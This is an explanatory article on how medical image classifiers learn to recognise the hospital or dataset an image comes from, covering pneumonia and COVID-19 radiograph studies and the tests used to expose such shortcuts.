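# Testing at outside hospitals whether shortcut corrections in medical imaging models worked

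## How a diagnostic model comes to recognise the hospital

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture of the body, such as a chest radiograph or a slide of stained tissue, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each disease it covers, with higher numbers meaning the disease is more likely. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and developers usually train them on images from a handful of hospitals. They often do worse at other hospitals. One reason is that a network can learn to recognise the site, meaning the hospital, department or dataset an image comes from, and base its prediction partly on that. Researchers have published many corrections for this fault, but whether a corrected model works at a hospital that supplied none of its training images has to be tested separately.

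### Training and scoring a classifier

Each training image is labelled 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. The network turns the pixels into a probability p, and a loss function penalizes the gap between p and the label. Most groups use cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −log p for a diseased image and −log(1 − p) for a healthy one. For a diseased image, the penalty is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. After each small batch of images, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the average penalty. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) used batches of 16 radiographs and went through the whole collection three times. Computer scientists call this ordinary procedure empirical risk minimization (ERM) because it minimizes the average error on the pooled data. The penalty depends only on the label and the output, so a correct answer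 based on a letter in the corner of the film is penalized no more than one based on the lung.

Developers hold back part of the data to test the model. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a study of three hospital systems, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) put 70% of patients in a training set, 10% in a tuning set used to decide when to stop training, and 20% in a test set. This is an internal test because the test images come from the same sites as the training images. An external test uses images from a site not used in training or tuning.

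Suppose a test set holds ten radiographs, four with pneumonia and six without. The network gives the sick patients scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the healthy ones 0.7, 0.35, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. In 21 of the 24 possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick patient has the higher score. That share, 0.875, is the AUC; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To act on the scores, a hospital needs a cut-off. At 0.5, the network flags three of the four sick patients, a sensitivity of 75%, and correctly leaves five of the six healthy ones unflagged, a specificity of 83%. Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match how often patients are actually sick. Here the scores add up to 4.0 and four patients are sick, so they match on average.

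If every score is divided by ten, their order stays the same, and so does the AUC. But the 0.5 cut-off becomes useless because no score reaches it, and sensitivity drops to zero. The scores also add up to only 0.4 predicted cases when there are four.

### The public collections

Studies in this field repeatedly use five public collections of chest radiographs. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released *ChestX-ray8*, which has 108,948 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and eight disease labels, then extended it to 112,120 images and fourteen labels as ChestX-ray14. Irvin and colleagues built CheXpert at Stanford, and Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) built *MIMIC-CXR* from images taken at a Boston hospital. *PadChest* (2019) describes a Spanish collection. The Indiana collection, or OpenI, is far smaller, but people rather than software assigned its labels.

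| Collection | Where and when | Images | Patients | Who they were | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, 1992–2015 | 112,120, all frontal | 30,805 | Inpatient/outpatient mix not reported | Software reading the reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | Inpatients and outpatients | Software, with an "uncertain" option |
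| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | People with a chest radiograph from the emergency department | Usually the CheXpert software |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, 2009–2017 | 160,868 | About 67,000 | Patients of one general hospital | Software; people checked 27% |
| Indiana (OpenI) | Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 7,470, of which 3,807 frontal | 3,683 with a frontal image | Outpatients | People reading the reports |

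The PadChest figure comes from Rafferty and Rajan (2025), *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*; the collection's own description gives 168,861. Many developers have trained on these images, so newer collections are useful for testing. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) uses one of them, TAIX-Ray, a set of bedside radiographs from Aachen released in April 2026.

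### What gives a site away

A chest radiograph shows more than the patient's chest. Technicians mark the side of the body with a metal or printed L or R, called a laterality marker, often in a way peculiar to their hospital. Machines also print text on the image. Johnson and colleagues checked 6,900 MIMIC-CXR images by eye and found text naming the hospital unit, such as "MICU" for the medical intensive care unit. Scanner makes differ too, sometimes within one building. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues found Konica Minolta machines on the inpatient wards and Fujifilm machines in the emergency department. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with light and dark inverted.

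Software also leaves traces. Hospitals resize, compress and adjust the contrast of images in different ways, and so do the teams that prepare images for public release. Wang and colleagues, for example, shrank the NIH images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and rescaled their brightness. Together, all these features make up the site signature.

Patient positioning can also help a model recognise the hospital. For a PA view, the X-ray beam passes from back to front, and the patient normally stands. Patients too ill to stand get an AP view, front to back, usually from a portable machine at the bedside. In MIMIC-CXR, according to Johnson and colleagues, 66% of the images come from examinations with a PA and a side view, and 33% from portable AP examinations. A hospital with many bedridden patients produces many AP views, so the view is a clue to both the site and how sick the patient is.

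Standardising chest radiographs does little to stop a model recognising which collection they came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal radiographs from each of the four large collections. They saved all the images with the same compression and at the same size, cropped them to the lungs, and covered the top corners, where markers usually sit, with black patches. A standard network trained to name the collection was still right 99.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With everything except the lungs and heart blanked out, accuracy was 99.0%. Even when the cropped images were only 32 by 32 pixels, it was 93.7%. Randomly shuffling all the pixels, which destroys every shape and leaves only the mix of brightness, lowered accuracy to 62.5%.

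Dack and Dai conclude that the signature is in brightness and texture and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The claim about anatomy looks too strong, because the same network scored 88.6% from bare outlines of the organs, without any brightness information. The lungs fill more of the frame in PadChest than in the other three collections, which could be due to cropping, posture or the patients themselves.

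Their sample also mixed PA and AP views, and the collections may differ in that mix. Rafferty and Rajan kept only PA views but left the markers in place, and their network still recognised 98.5% of images on average. The two experiments make it unlikely that markers alone or views alone explain the result, but neither experiment removed both at once. Both studies also used public releases, so some of what the networks recognised may come from how the datasets were prepared for release rather than from the hospitals.

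Models can also recognise where other kinds of image come from. Laboratories differ in the dyes and procedures they use to stain tissue for the microscope, and in their slide scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) used slides from five medical centres and five types of cancer to examine ten foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. For brain MRI, *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* reports 85% accuracy in telling 41 sites apart, both before and after the researchers evened out differences in intensity.

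All these experimenters trained a classifier to identify the site, but a diagnostic network can learn to do this without being trained for it. *Biased data, biased AI* reports that a network trained only to distinguish cancer subtypes had also learned to identify the source hospital. The study does not establish whether the network used that information in its diagnoses.

### Why recognising the site pays

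It pays because the site predicts the label. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from the NIH. This share is the prevalence. Bayes's rule splits the log-odds of disease, given an image and its site, into two parts:

log [P(disease | image, site) / P(healthy | image, site)] = log [P(image | disease, site) / P(image | healthy, site)] + log [P(disease | site) / P(healthy | site)]

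The term after the equals sign is the evidence in the image, meaning how much more often such an image occurs among diseased patients at that site than among healthy ones. The last term is the log-odds of disease at the site before the image is considered. The odds are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988, or 0.012, at the NIH. Recognising the site therefore shifts the odds about 43-fold without any evidence from the lungs.

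A suspicious image whose content multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five implies a 72% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai but 6% at the NIH. A reassuring image whose content divides the odds by five still implies a 9% probability at Mount Sinai, so it ranks above the suspicious image from the NIH.

Training rewards a model for recognising the hospital. In a pool drawn half from each hospital, the average prevalence would be 17.7%, and a model that predicted 0.177 for every image would have an average cross-entropy of 0.467. A model that recognised only the site, and predicted that site's prevalence (0.342 or 0.012), would get 0.354, almost a quarter less. Because the image reveals the site, the best possible predictor on the pooled data includes the site term, and a network that uses it has solved the training problem correctly.

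At a new hospital the site term is wrong. The network was not trained on this hospital's signature and may add the amount it learned for a similar one. If it adds the same amount to every image, the ranking within that hospital and the AUC there stay the same, but the cut-off and calibration will be wrong, and the AUC of several hospitals pooled may change. If the amount varies between images, for example with the view or the marker, the ranking gets worse too.

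Rafferty and Rajan measured both kinds of transfer. A network they trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average AUC of 0.914 there and only slightly less, 0.882, on PadChest. But with the cut-offs set on ChestX-ray14, its specificity fell from 76% to 18%. The same type of network, trained on MIMIC-CXR, had an AUC of 0.873 there and 0.516 on CheXpert, which is close to guessing. Either pattern could come from a misplaced site term or from other causes.

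### Shortcuts, overfitting and different patients

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes shortcut learning as the use of correlations that predict the label in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. Other authors use the terms spurious correlations, confounders or "Clever Hans" behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

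Unlike a network that has learned a site shortcut, an overfitted network does worse on any new image, including those from the training hospitals, because it has memorised peculiarities of its training images. Developers can detect overfitting with an internal test and guard against it by stopping training when the score on the tuning set no longer improves. Neither measure helps against a site shortcut, because the held-out images from those hospitals have the same signatures and prevalences as the training images.

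Patients themselves also differ between hospitals. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Most Mount Sinai images were portable films of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. A network that responded only to disease could still perform worse at another hospital because the disease is milder there or the patients are older. In one internal test on ChestX-ray14, Rafferty and Rajan found an AUC of 0.938 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.612 for those over 65. The older group makes up 12% of their ChestX-ray14 sample and 63% of their PadChest sample.

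Labels also vary between hospitals. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues counted a radiograph as positive when the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. This rule is looser than the NIH's and probably explains part of the gap in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai (34.2%) and the NIH (1.2%). Labels can also be wrong. Two radiologists checked 240 images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert for Rafferty and Rajan, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. A drop in performance at an outside hospital therefore doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

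A model whose score holds steady at outside hospitals may still rely on a shortcut. A chest drain is a tube that treats a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. Drains are frequent among the NIH images labelled pneumothorax, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to find the tube. Because other hospitals use drains too, such a network might pass several external tests and still miss patients who arrive in the emergency department with an untreated collapse, who most need the diagnosis.

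Müller and Berens sort the published corrections into those that change the data, for instance by rebalancing it or masking the cue, and those that change the model or its training. A correction that works may well lower the model's score at the hospitals that supplied its training data, because it removes a cue that did predict the label there. The score at an outside hospital depends on that hospital's patients and labels as much as on the model. Neither score alone therefore shows whether the corrected model now detects the disease itself.

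## Pneumonia detectors that learned where the radiograph was taken

The best-known evidence that diagnostic networks learn to recognize the hospital where an image was taken comes from Zech and colleagues, who tested pneumonia detectors across three American hospital systems. They knew of no earlier study that had checked whether neural networks for radiology worked at outside hospitals. They first rebuilt CheXNet, whose developers had reported results on NIH radiographs, then trained and tested it on images from elsewhere as well.

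The researchers had 158,323 frontal radiographs: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. They used a DenseNet-121, a standard network with about seven million parameters, that had already been trained to classify everyday photographs. They shrank every radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels and trained three versions of the network, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They trained each version to detect nine findings at once, hoping the extra labels would help, but evaluated only the pneumonia scores. For pneumonia, they kept all the Indiana images for testing.

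### Scores at the training hospitals and outside

The table gives the AUC for pneumonia of each version on each test set.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The external score was significantly lower than the internal score in three of the five possible comparisons. The NIH model did worse at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model did worse at the NIH, and the jointly trained model scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but 0.815 at Indiana. Neither single-site model did significantly worse at Indiana than at its own site.

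The fall from 0.931 to 0.815, the result people usually cite, is easy to misread because the first figure comes from pooling patients from two hospitals. Tested on one hospital at a time, the joint model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the models trained at those hospitals alone. Pooling raised the score by adding pairs of patients from different hospitals for the model to rank. Given the sizes of the test sets and the pneumonia rates, nearly three-quarters of all the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Anyone who can tell the hospitals apart can rank those pairs correctly without looking at the lungs, and ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. To reach 0.931, the joint model must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly.

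All the patients at Indiana come from one hospital system, so this advantage disappears there. The joint model's score of 0.815 at Indiana is no worse than its score within either training hospital, and it is higher than either single-site model's score at Indiana. The drop therefore shows mainly that the internal score was inflated. It doesn't by itself show that recognising the hospital made the model worse at reading Indiana's radiographs, although the score at Indiana fell when the researchers exaggerated the difference in pneumonia rates between the training hospitals.

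The two single-site declines need a different explanation, because a network trained only on NIH images can't have learned that Mount Sinai patients are more often sick. Differences in patients, labels and image quality could lower its score at Mount Sinai, and so could a shortcut that works only at the NIH.

Zech and colleagues also assessed the detectors as screening tools, with the cut-off set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. At Indiana, the joint model caught 38 of the 39 cases but also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 patients without pneumonia. Even this overstates how useful the model would be in practice, because the researchers chose the cut-off separately for each test set, which a hospital could do only if it had labelled images of its own. Calibration was also poor. The slope relating predicted to actual risk, which should be 1, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at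 the NIH and 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai.

### The metal marker and the rest of the image

To see how much the images reveal about their origin, the researchers trained another network to identify the hospital system each came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, more than 99.9% in both cases. For Indiana, which supplied far fewer training images, it was correct for 737 of 771, or 95.6%.

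They then looked for the parts of the image that identified the hospital. The network's last image-processing layer divides a radiograph into a 7 by 7 grid, and the researchers computed the probability of each hospital from each region separately. Heatmaps of single images showed that the metal laterality marker was especially influential, and on average the corners of the image contributed most. But the network didn't need the marker, because many other regions were enough to identify the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions each identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The count ranged from 21 to 49 per image.

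That count probably overstates how many separate clues there are. By the last layer, each region carries information from the pixels around it, so a marker in the corner can affect neighbouring regions. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test by cropping each image to its centre before training. With the central 64 by 64 pixels of a 224-pixel image, their network correctly identified which of four public collections the image came from 97.4% of the time. With only 8 by 8 pixels, it was right 73.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

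A network could tell CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time, even from the 8-by-8 crop. Dack and Dai report that they obtained the NIH and PadChest images as PNG files, while the other two collections were already JPEGs. Traces of JPEG compression may therefore explain this result, rather than anything the hospitals did. Dack and Dai also confirmed that the marker is unnecessary, since accuracy hardly changed when they enlarged the black patches over the top corners.

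A network trained to name the hospital will use any clue it can find, but a pneumonia detector might ignore those clues. The evidence that detectors use them is weaker. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post by one of the researchers, shows heatmaps of an NIH-trained diagnostic network. One radiograph had possible signs of pneumonia in the lower right lung. The network ranked it among the most suspicious 2.5% of images, but the strongest evidence for pneumonia came from the lower edges of the frame, and two of the most worrying parts of the lung counted against it. In another image, the printed word "PORTABLE" and the laterality markers raised the score. For an enlarged heart, the network responded to the heart, but also to the marker and the label.

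These are a few chosen examples, and heatmaps are inexact, as Zech and colleagues acknowledge. They show that a detector can respond to the marker but not how often it does. A similar pattern appeared in radiographs of the arm and hand. *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that a network's heatmaps centred on the side markers and technicians' initials until black boxes covered them, and then on the bones.

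The blog post also points out that the "PORTABLE" cue would probably work at other hospitals. As with chest drains, an external test might therefore not expose a detector that relied on it.

### Wards and emergency department in one hospital

Even a model trained and used at a single hospital can be vulnerable to this shortcut, because its radiographs may differ by department. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues had 28,841 portable radiographs from the inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department, and they trained a network to tell the two apart. It correctly classified every test image, 5,805 from the wards and 449 from the emergency department.

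The reason was the difference in scanner makes. The Fujifilm images from the emergency department had inverted colours and distinctive text marking the side of the body and the portable machine. The researchers noticed these differences only afterwards, when they looked through the images.

Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of portable radiographs) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so knowing the department helps to predict the label, though far less than knowing the hospital does. The odds of pneumonia were about 1.4 times as high on the wards as in the emergency department, but 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at the NIH. The researchers did not test whether their pneumonia detectors used the department, and an ordinary internal test would not have revealed such use.

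Some of the same researchers studied this question in hip fractures, using about 23,600 hip radiographs from 11 scanners (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*). Networks could identify the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. The fracture detector had an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. When the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched them on hospital variables such as scanner and department, it dropped to 0.52, no better than chance.

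This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it shows how much of the detector's performance depended on those variables. But not every detector fails this way. When Badgeley and colleagues tested another group's hip fracture model with the same kind of matching, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on.

### What the 2018 study could not settle

Only 39 of the Indiana radiographs were positive for pneumonia, so the confidence intervals there were wide. Zech and colleagues say they may have missed some real declines for this reason. The two non-significant comparisons therefore don't show that single-site models work equally well at Indiana.

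The labels are another weakness. The Mount Sinai images came without labels, so the researchers labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a text classifier to label the rest. According to the preprint *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the classifier found 34 of the 41 pneumonia cases in 122 held-out reports and wrongly labelled 7 of the other 81 as pneumonia. Mount Sinai's looser rule for counting pneumonia also makes its labels hard to compare with those in the other two sets.

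The mix of inpatients and outpatients differed too, and the researchers say they can't fully separate these influences. They also didn't fix an analysis plan in advance. They suspect that shrinking the images to 224 pixels removed subtle signs of disease and made the networks rely more on other cues.

### Later studies

Larger comparisons soon confirmed that pneumonia detectors often do worse at outside hospitals, but also showed that the results depend heavily on which hospitals are chosen. In *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019) trained the same type of network on each of four public collections and tested each network on all four. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows.

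| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.757 | 0.597 | 0.663 | 0.737 |
| CheXpert | 0.729 | 0.762 | 0.691 | 0.727 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.766 | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.806 |
| PadChest | 0.649 | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.799 |

The NIH model's performance fell by 0.16 on CheXpert images but by only 0.02 on PadChest images. The MIMIC-CXR model did better on NIH and PadChest images than on MIMIC-CXR images. It also did slightly better on each of those two datasets than the model trained on it. A model can therefore look robust or fragile depending on which outside hospital is used to test it.

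Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that the main problem for generalization is the labels, not the images. Other teams had relabelled some of the NIH radiographs, and their pneumonia labels agreed poorly with the original ones, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement on positive cases that runs from 0 to 1) as low as 0.10. Models transferred well for some findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and badly for others. Cohen and colleagues would have expected less variation between findings if only the appearance of the images had changed.

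Their argument is a good explanation for the declines of single-site models, including those in the 2018 study. It doesn't explain why the joint model scored 0.931 on the two hospitals pooled but no more than 0.805 on either one alone. Labelling differences can also create a site shortcut. Mount Sinai's looser rule raised its recorded pneumonia rate, which made the hospital a better predictor of the label.

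Compton and colleagues tested whether the pooling problem extends beyond one pair of hospitals. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on one public collection, then added a second, for every pairing of four collections and each of nine labels. They measured accuracy in the worst of four groups (the sick and the healthy at each of the two hospitals) rather than the average score. Adding the second hospital's data lowered accuracy in the worst group in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the others, as expected if the network had begun to use the hospital to make its predictions.

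Pneumonia detection was among the tasks that worsened most, while detection of an enlarged heart nearly always improved. Compton and colleagues suggest that networks rely more on clues to the hospital when the disease is hard to see, which is consistent with the heatmaps in the blog post. Some of the decline may have a simpler cause, because accuracy depends on the cut-off. Adding a hospital with little pneumonia can lower all the scores, so that more sick patients fall below the cut-off even if the network ignores where the image was taken.

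## COVID-19 detectors that learned which dataset an image came from

In the pneumonia studies, every hospital supplied patients with and without the disease. But developers trained many of the first COVID-19 detectors on positive radiographs from one collection and negative radiographs from another. A network could then classify every training image correctly by recognising which collection it came from, without learning anything about the disease.

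### How developers assembled the training sets

In early 2020, there was no public collection of COVID-19 radiographs for training. Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (*COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, 2020) built one by copying images from journal articles and websites such as Radiopaedia. They put the first images on the code-sharing site GitHub in February. By September they had 679 frontal radiographs from 412 people in 26 countries, and 468 of the images showed patients with COVID-19. They had no control over any changes made to an image between the hospital's archive and the published PDF, and they called the collection "very biased and unbalanced".

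The GitHub collection had few negative images, so developers took those from older and much larger collections. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) assembled a collection called COVIDx to train and test their widely cited detector, *COVID-Net*. COVIDx had 358 COVID-19 images from the GitHub collection and similar sources. All 8,066 patients without pneumonia came from a competition dataset that reused NIH radiographs. Some images of other kinds of pneumonia came from the GitHub collection, so source and label matched closely but not perfectly.

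Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, looked at 46 papers that reported accuracies above 90%. They list 26 that used the GitHub collection and 20 that used a Chinese set of children's radiographs for comparison. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, point out that the children in that set were one to five years old, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could separate the two groups by rib cage size. Ben Ahmed and colleagues also list 15 earlier detectors. Only one team had tested its detector on a source absent from the training data, and its specificity there was 40%.

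### Why a perfect match is the worst case

The odds of pneumonia were 43 times higher for an image from Mount Sinai than for one from the NIH, but strong evidence from the lungs could still outweigh that difference. If every image from one source is positive and every image from the other is negative, the site term in the log-odds of disease is plus infinity for the first source and minus infinity for the second, so nothing in the lungs can change the best prediction on the training data. A network that recognises the source perfectly can reduce its cross-entropy to zero, leaving no error that it could reduce by learning signs of disease.

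The perfect match between source and diagnosis also makes the fault harder to find. Zech and colleagues could score their joint model at each hospital separately and see that the pooled AUC was inflated. Here, no source contains both sick and healthy patients, so AUC can't be calculated within a source. A developer also can't rebalance the data by giving more weight to healthy patients from the COVID-positive source, because there are none.

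Some corrections train a network so that its internal features no longer reveal the source of an image. In these training sets, the source and the label can each be inferred exactly from the other. Features that carry no information about the source therefore carry none about the label, and the network can only guess. Any real sign of COVID-19 in the features also predicts the source, so the training penalises it along with the shortcuts.

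DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rule out a popular group of these methods for this reason. Janizek adds that techniques for weaker associations fail when the association is perfect, according to an account by their department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). To separate disease from source, developers need either images that don't fit the association, such as scans of healthy patients from the source that supplied the COVID-positive images, or outside knowledge of which features are irrelevant.

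### Training on one pair of collections and testing on another

DeGrave and colleagues published the journal version of their study in 2021. They built two datasets, each from one all-positive and one all-negative collection.

| | Positive images | Negative images |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 from the GitHub collection | 112,120 from the NIH |
| Dataset II | 1,596 from BIMCV-COVID-19+, several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 from PadChest, one hospital in the same region |

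The researchers built Dataset I to match how developers had trained the popular detectors. They intended Dataset II to be a fairer case, with both halves from one region and one research team. They kept only PA and upright AP views. They trained a DenseNet-121, the type of network Zech and colleagues had used, on each dataset and tested it externally on the other.

The networks trained on Dataset I scored highly on the internal test but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. If that loss is counted from 0.5, a near-perfect score would fall to about 0.75. Networks trained on Dataset II also scored highly on the internal test and poorly on the external one, although the researchers had expected that dataset to offer fewer shortcuts.

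The way Dataset II was built makes this result less surprising. Its two halves resembled each other more than those of Dataset I, but each image's source still matched its label perfectly. The PadChest images came from a single hospital and from earlier years, while the positive images came from several hospitals during the pandemic. Even a small difference in scanners or processing would have been enough to tell the two groups apart.

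### Ruling out other explanations

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. Large networks may be especially prone to picking up irrelevant cues, so the team tried a smaller network and a simple logistic regression on fixed image features, but the gap between internal and external scores was no smaller. Training the network on COVID-19 alone, rather than on 15 findings at once, didn't narrow the gap either.

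The labels could also have caused the gap. Images that doctors choose for a journal article probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish patients counted as positive if a laboratory test was positive, even if their lungs looked clear. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. These checks don't rule out every difference between the patients, but they make shortcuts the most likely explanation.

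The researchers next used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers and, in the GitHub images, arrows and other annotations that the journal authors had presumably added. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

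The researchers also trained two image-generating networks, one to make negative radiographs look positive and one to make positive radiographs look negative. The networks changed how white the lungs looked, as real disease does, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors usually classified an altered image as the class it had been changed to resemble. This shows that the networks had changed most of the features the detectors relied on, but it doesn't show how many of those features were in the lungs.

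### Swapping the markers

The researchers then swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative radiograph and measured the change in the detector's log-odds. The swap lowered the positive image's log-odds by 5.63, dividing its odds of COVID-19 by about 280, and raised the negative image's log-odds by 13.85, multiplying its odds by about a million.

Any edit to an image might change a network's score, so the researchers compared each result with the effects of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. None of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

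Shoulder position had a similar effect. The shoulders tended to reach the top border in the positive images but sat slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulder region of a negative image up to the top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, which multiplied the odds by about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

These edits show directly that the cues change the prediction, but the figures are for individual radiographs and don't give the average effect over a test set.

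Some of these cues also exist at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the view was AP or PA in images from outside the training data, and that the difference in positioning appeared in both datasets. Part of the external score may therefore also come from shortcuts. They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, but this is an inference, because they did not measure how much the shared cues contributed.

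### Detectors that follow the source

Ben Ahmed and colleagues independently reached a similar result with images cropped to the lungs. They trained a network to distinguish German COVID-19 patients from NIH patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The AUC was 1.00 on 30 held-out images from these two collections and 0.38 on images from four others. An AUC this far below 0.5 means that the network tended to give COVID-19 patients lower scores than the other patients. This could happen if the new negative images resembled the positive images used in training, but weak signs of disease would not cause it. When both classes in the training data came from the Valencia region, the AUC was 0.96 on the training collections and 0.63 on others.

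They also tried to correct the network by training it further on 80 images from each of two new collections. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the positive collection and from 12% to 94% on the negative one. But again, all the positives came from one source and all the negatives from the other, so the network may simply have learned to recognise a second pair of sources, and heatmaps did not settle whether it had.

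Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, ran a reversed-correlation test using positive and negative images from both COVIDx and 11 Spanish centres. They trained four standard networks on COVIDx positives and Spanish negatives. The networks caught 84% to 94% of the positives in the internal test, but only 4% to 8% when the positives came from the Spanish centres.

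They then swapped the sources, training the networks on Spanish positives and COVIDx negatives. Judging by the published precision and sensitivity, these networks labelled roughly 95% or more of the Spanish negatives as COVID-19. In both arrangements, the networks gave Spanish images the label that Spanish images had in training.

Networks trained on Spanish images of both classes performed much worse but more consistently across the two datasets. Their sensitivity was 59% to 71% on Spanish images and 57% to 72% on COVIDx.

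### Contrast and sharpness

Developers can cover visible markers and arrows, but Dhont and colleagues found that blanking out everything except the lungs hardly changed the results of networks trained on COVIDx. They attribute the remaining shortcut to overall pixel values, even though they had already evened out the brightness of all the images.

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a way to look for two such differences, contrast and sharpness, before anyone trains a detector. They randomly split 46,894 normal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR in half and changed the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could use only contrast, because none of the patients had a disease label. They did the same for sharpness.

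The researchers used images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan to check the two networks. The positive and negative patients there came from the same hospitals and months. Neither network could separate the two groups well, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56 across five network designs. When the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group's images, the separation was perfect.

On COVIDx, the sharpness network separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast network with an AUC of 0.81, though neither had been trained on COVID-19. On three collections where positive and negative patients came from the same institutions, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues then trained one COVID-19 detector on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images.

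| Trained on | Internal test | Wisconsin | Valencia region | US multi-hospital collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The Henry Ford detector scored lower than the COVIDx detector on internal testing but far higher on every external test. Its AUC of just under 0.8 is probably closer to what these networks can achieve on chest radiographs. The comparison doesn't prove that contrast and sharpness caused the COVIDx detector's failure, because the two training sets also differed in their patients, labels and markers.

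The same method shows a risk in using synthetic images to fill gaps in a training set. The contrast network could distinguish realistic synthetic radiographs from real MIMIC-CXR images almost perfectly, so adding synthetic patients to only one class could create a new shortcut.

### External tests of published designs

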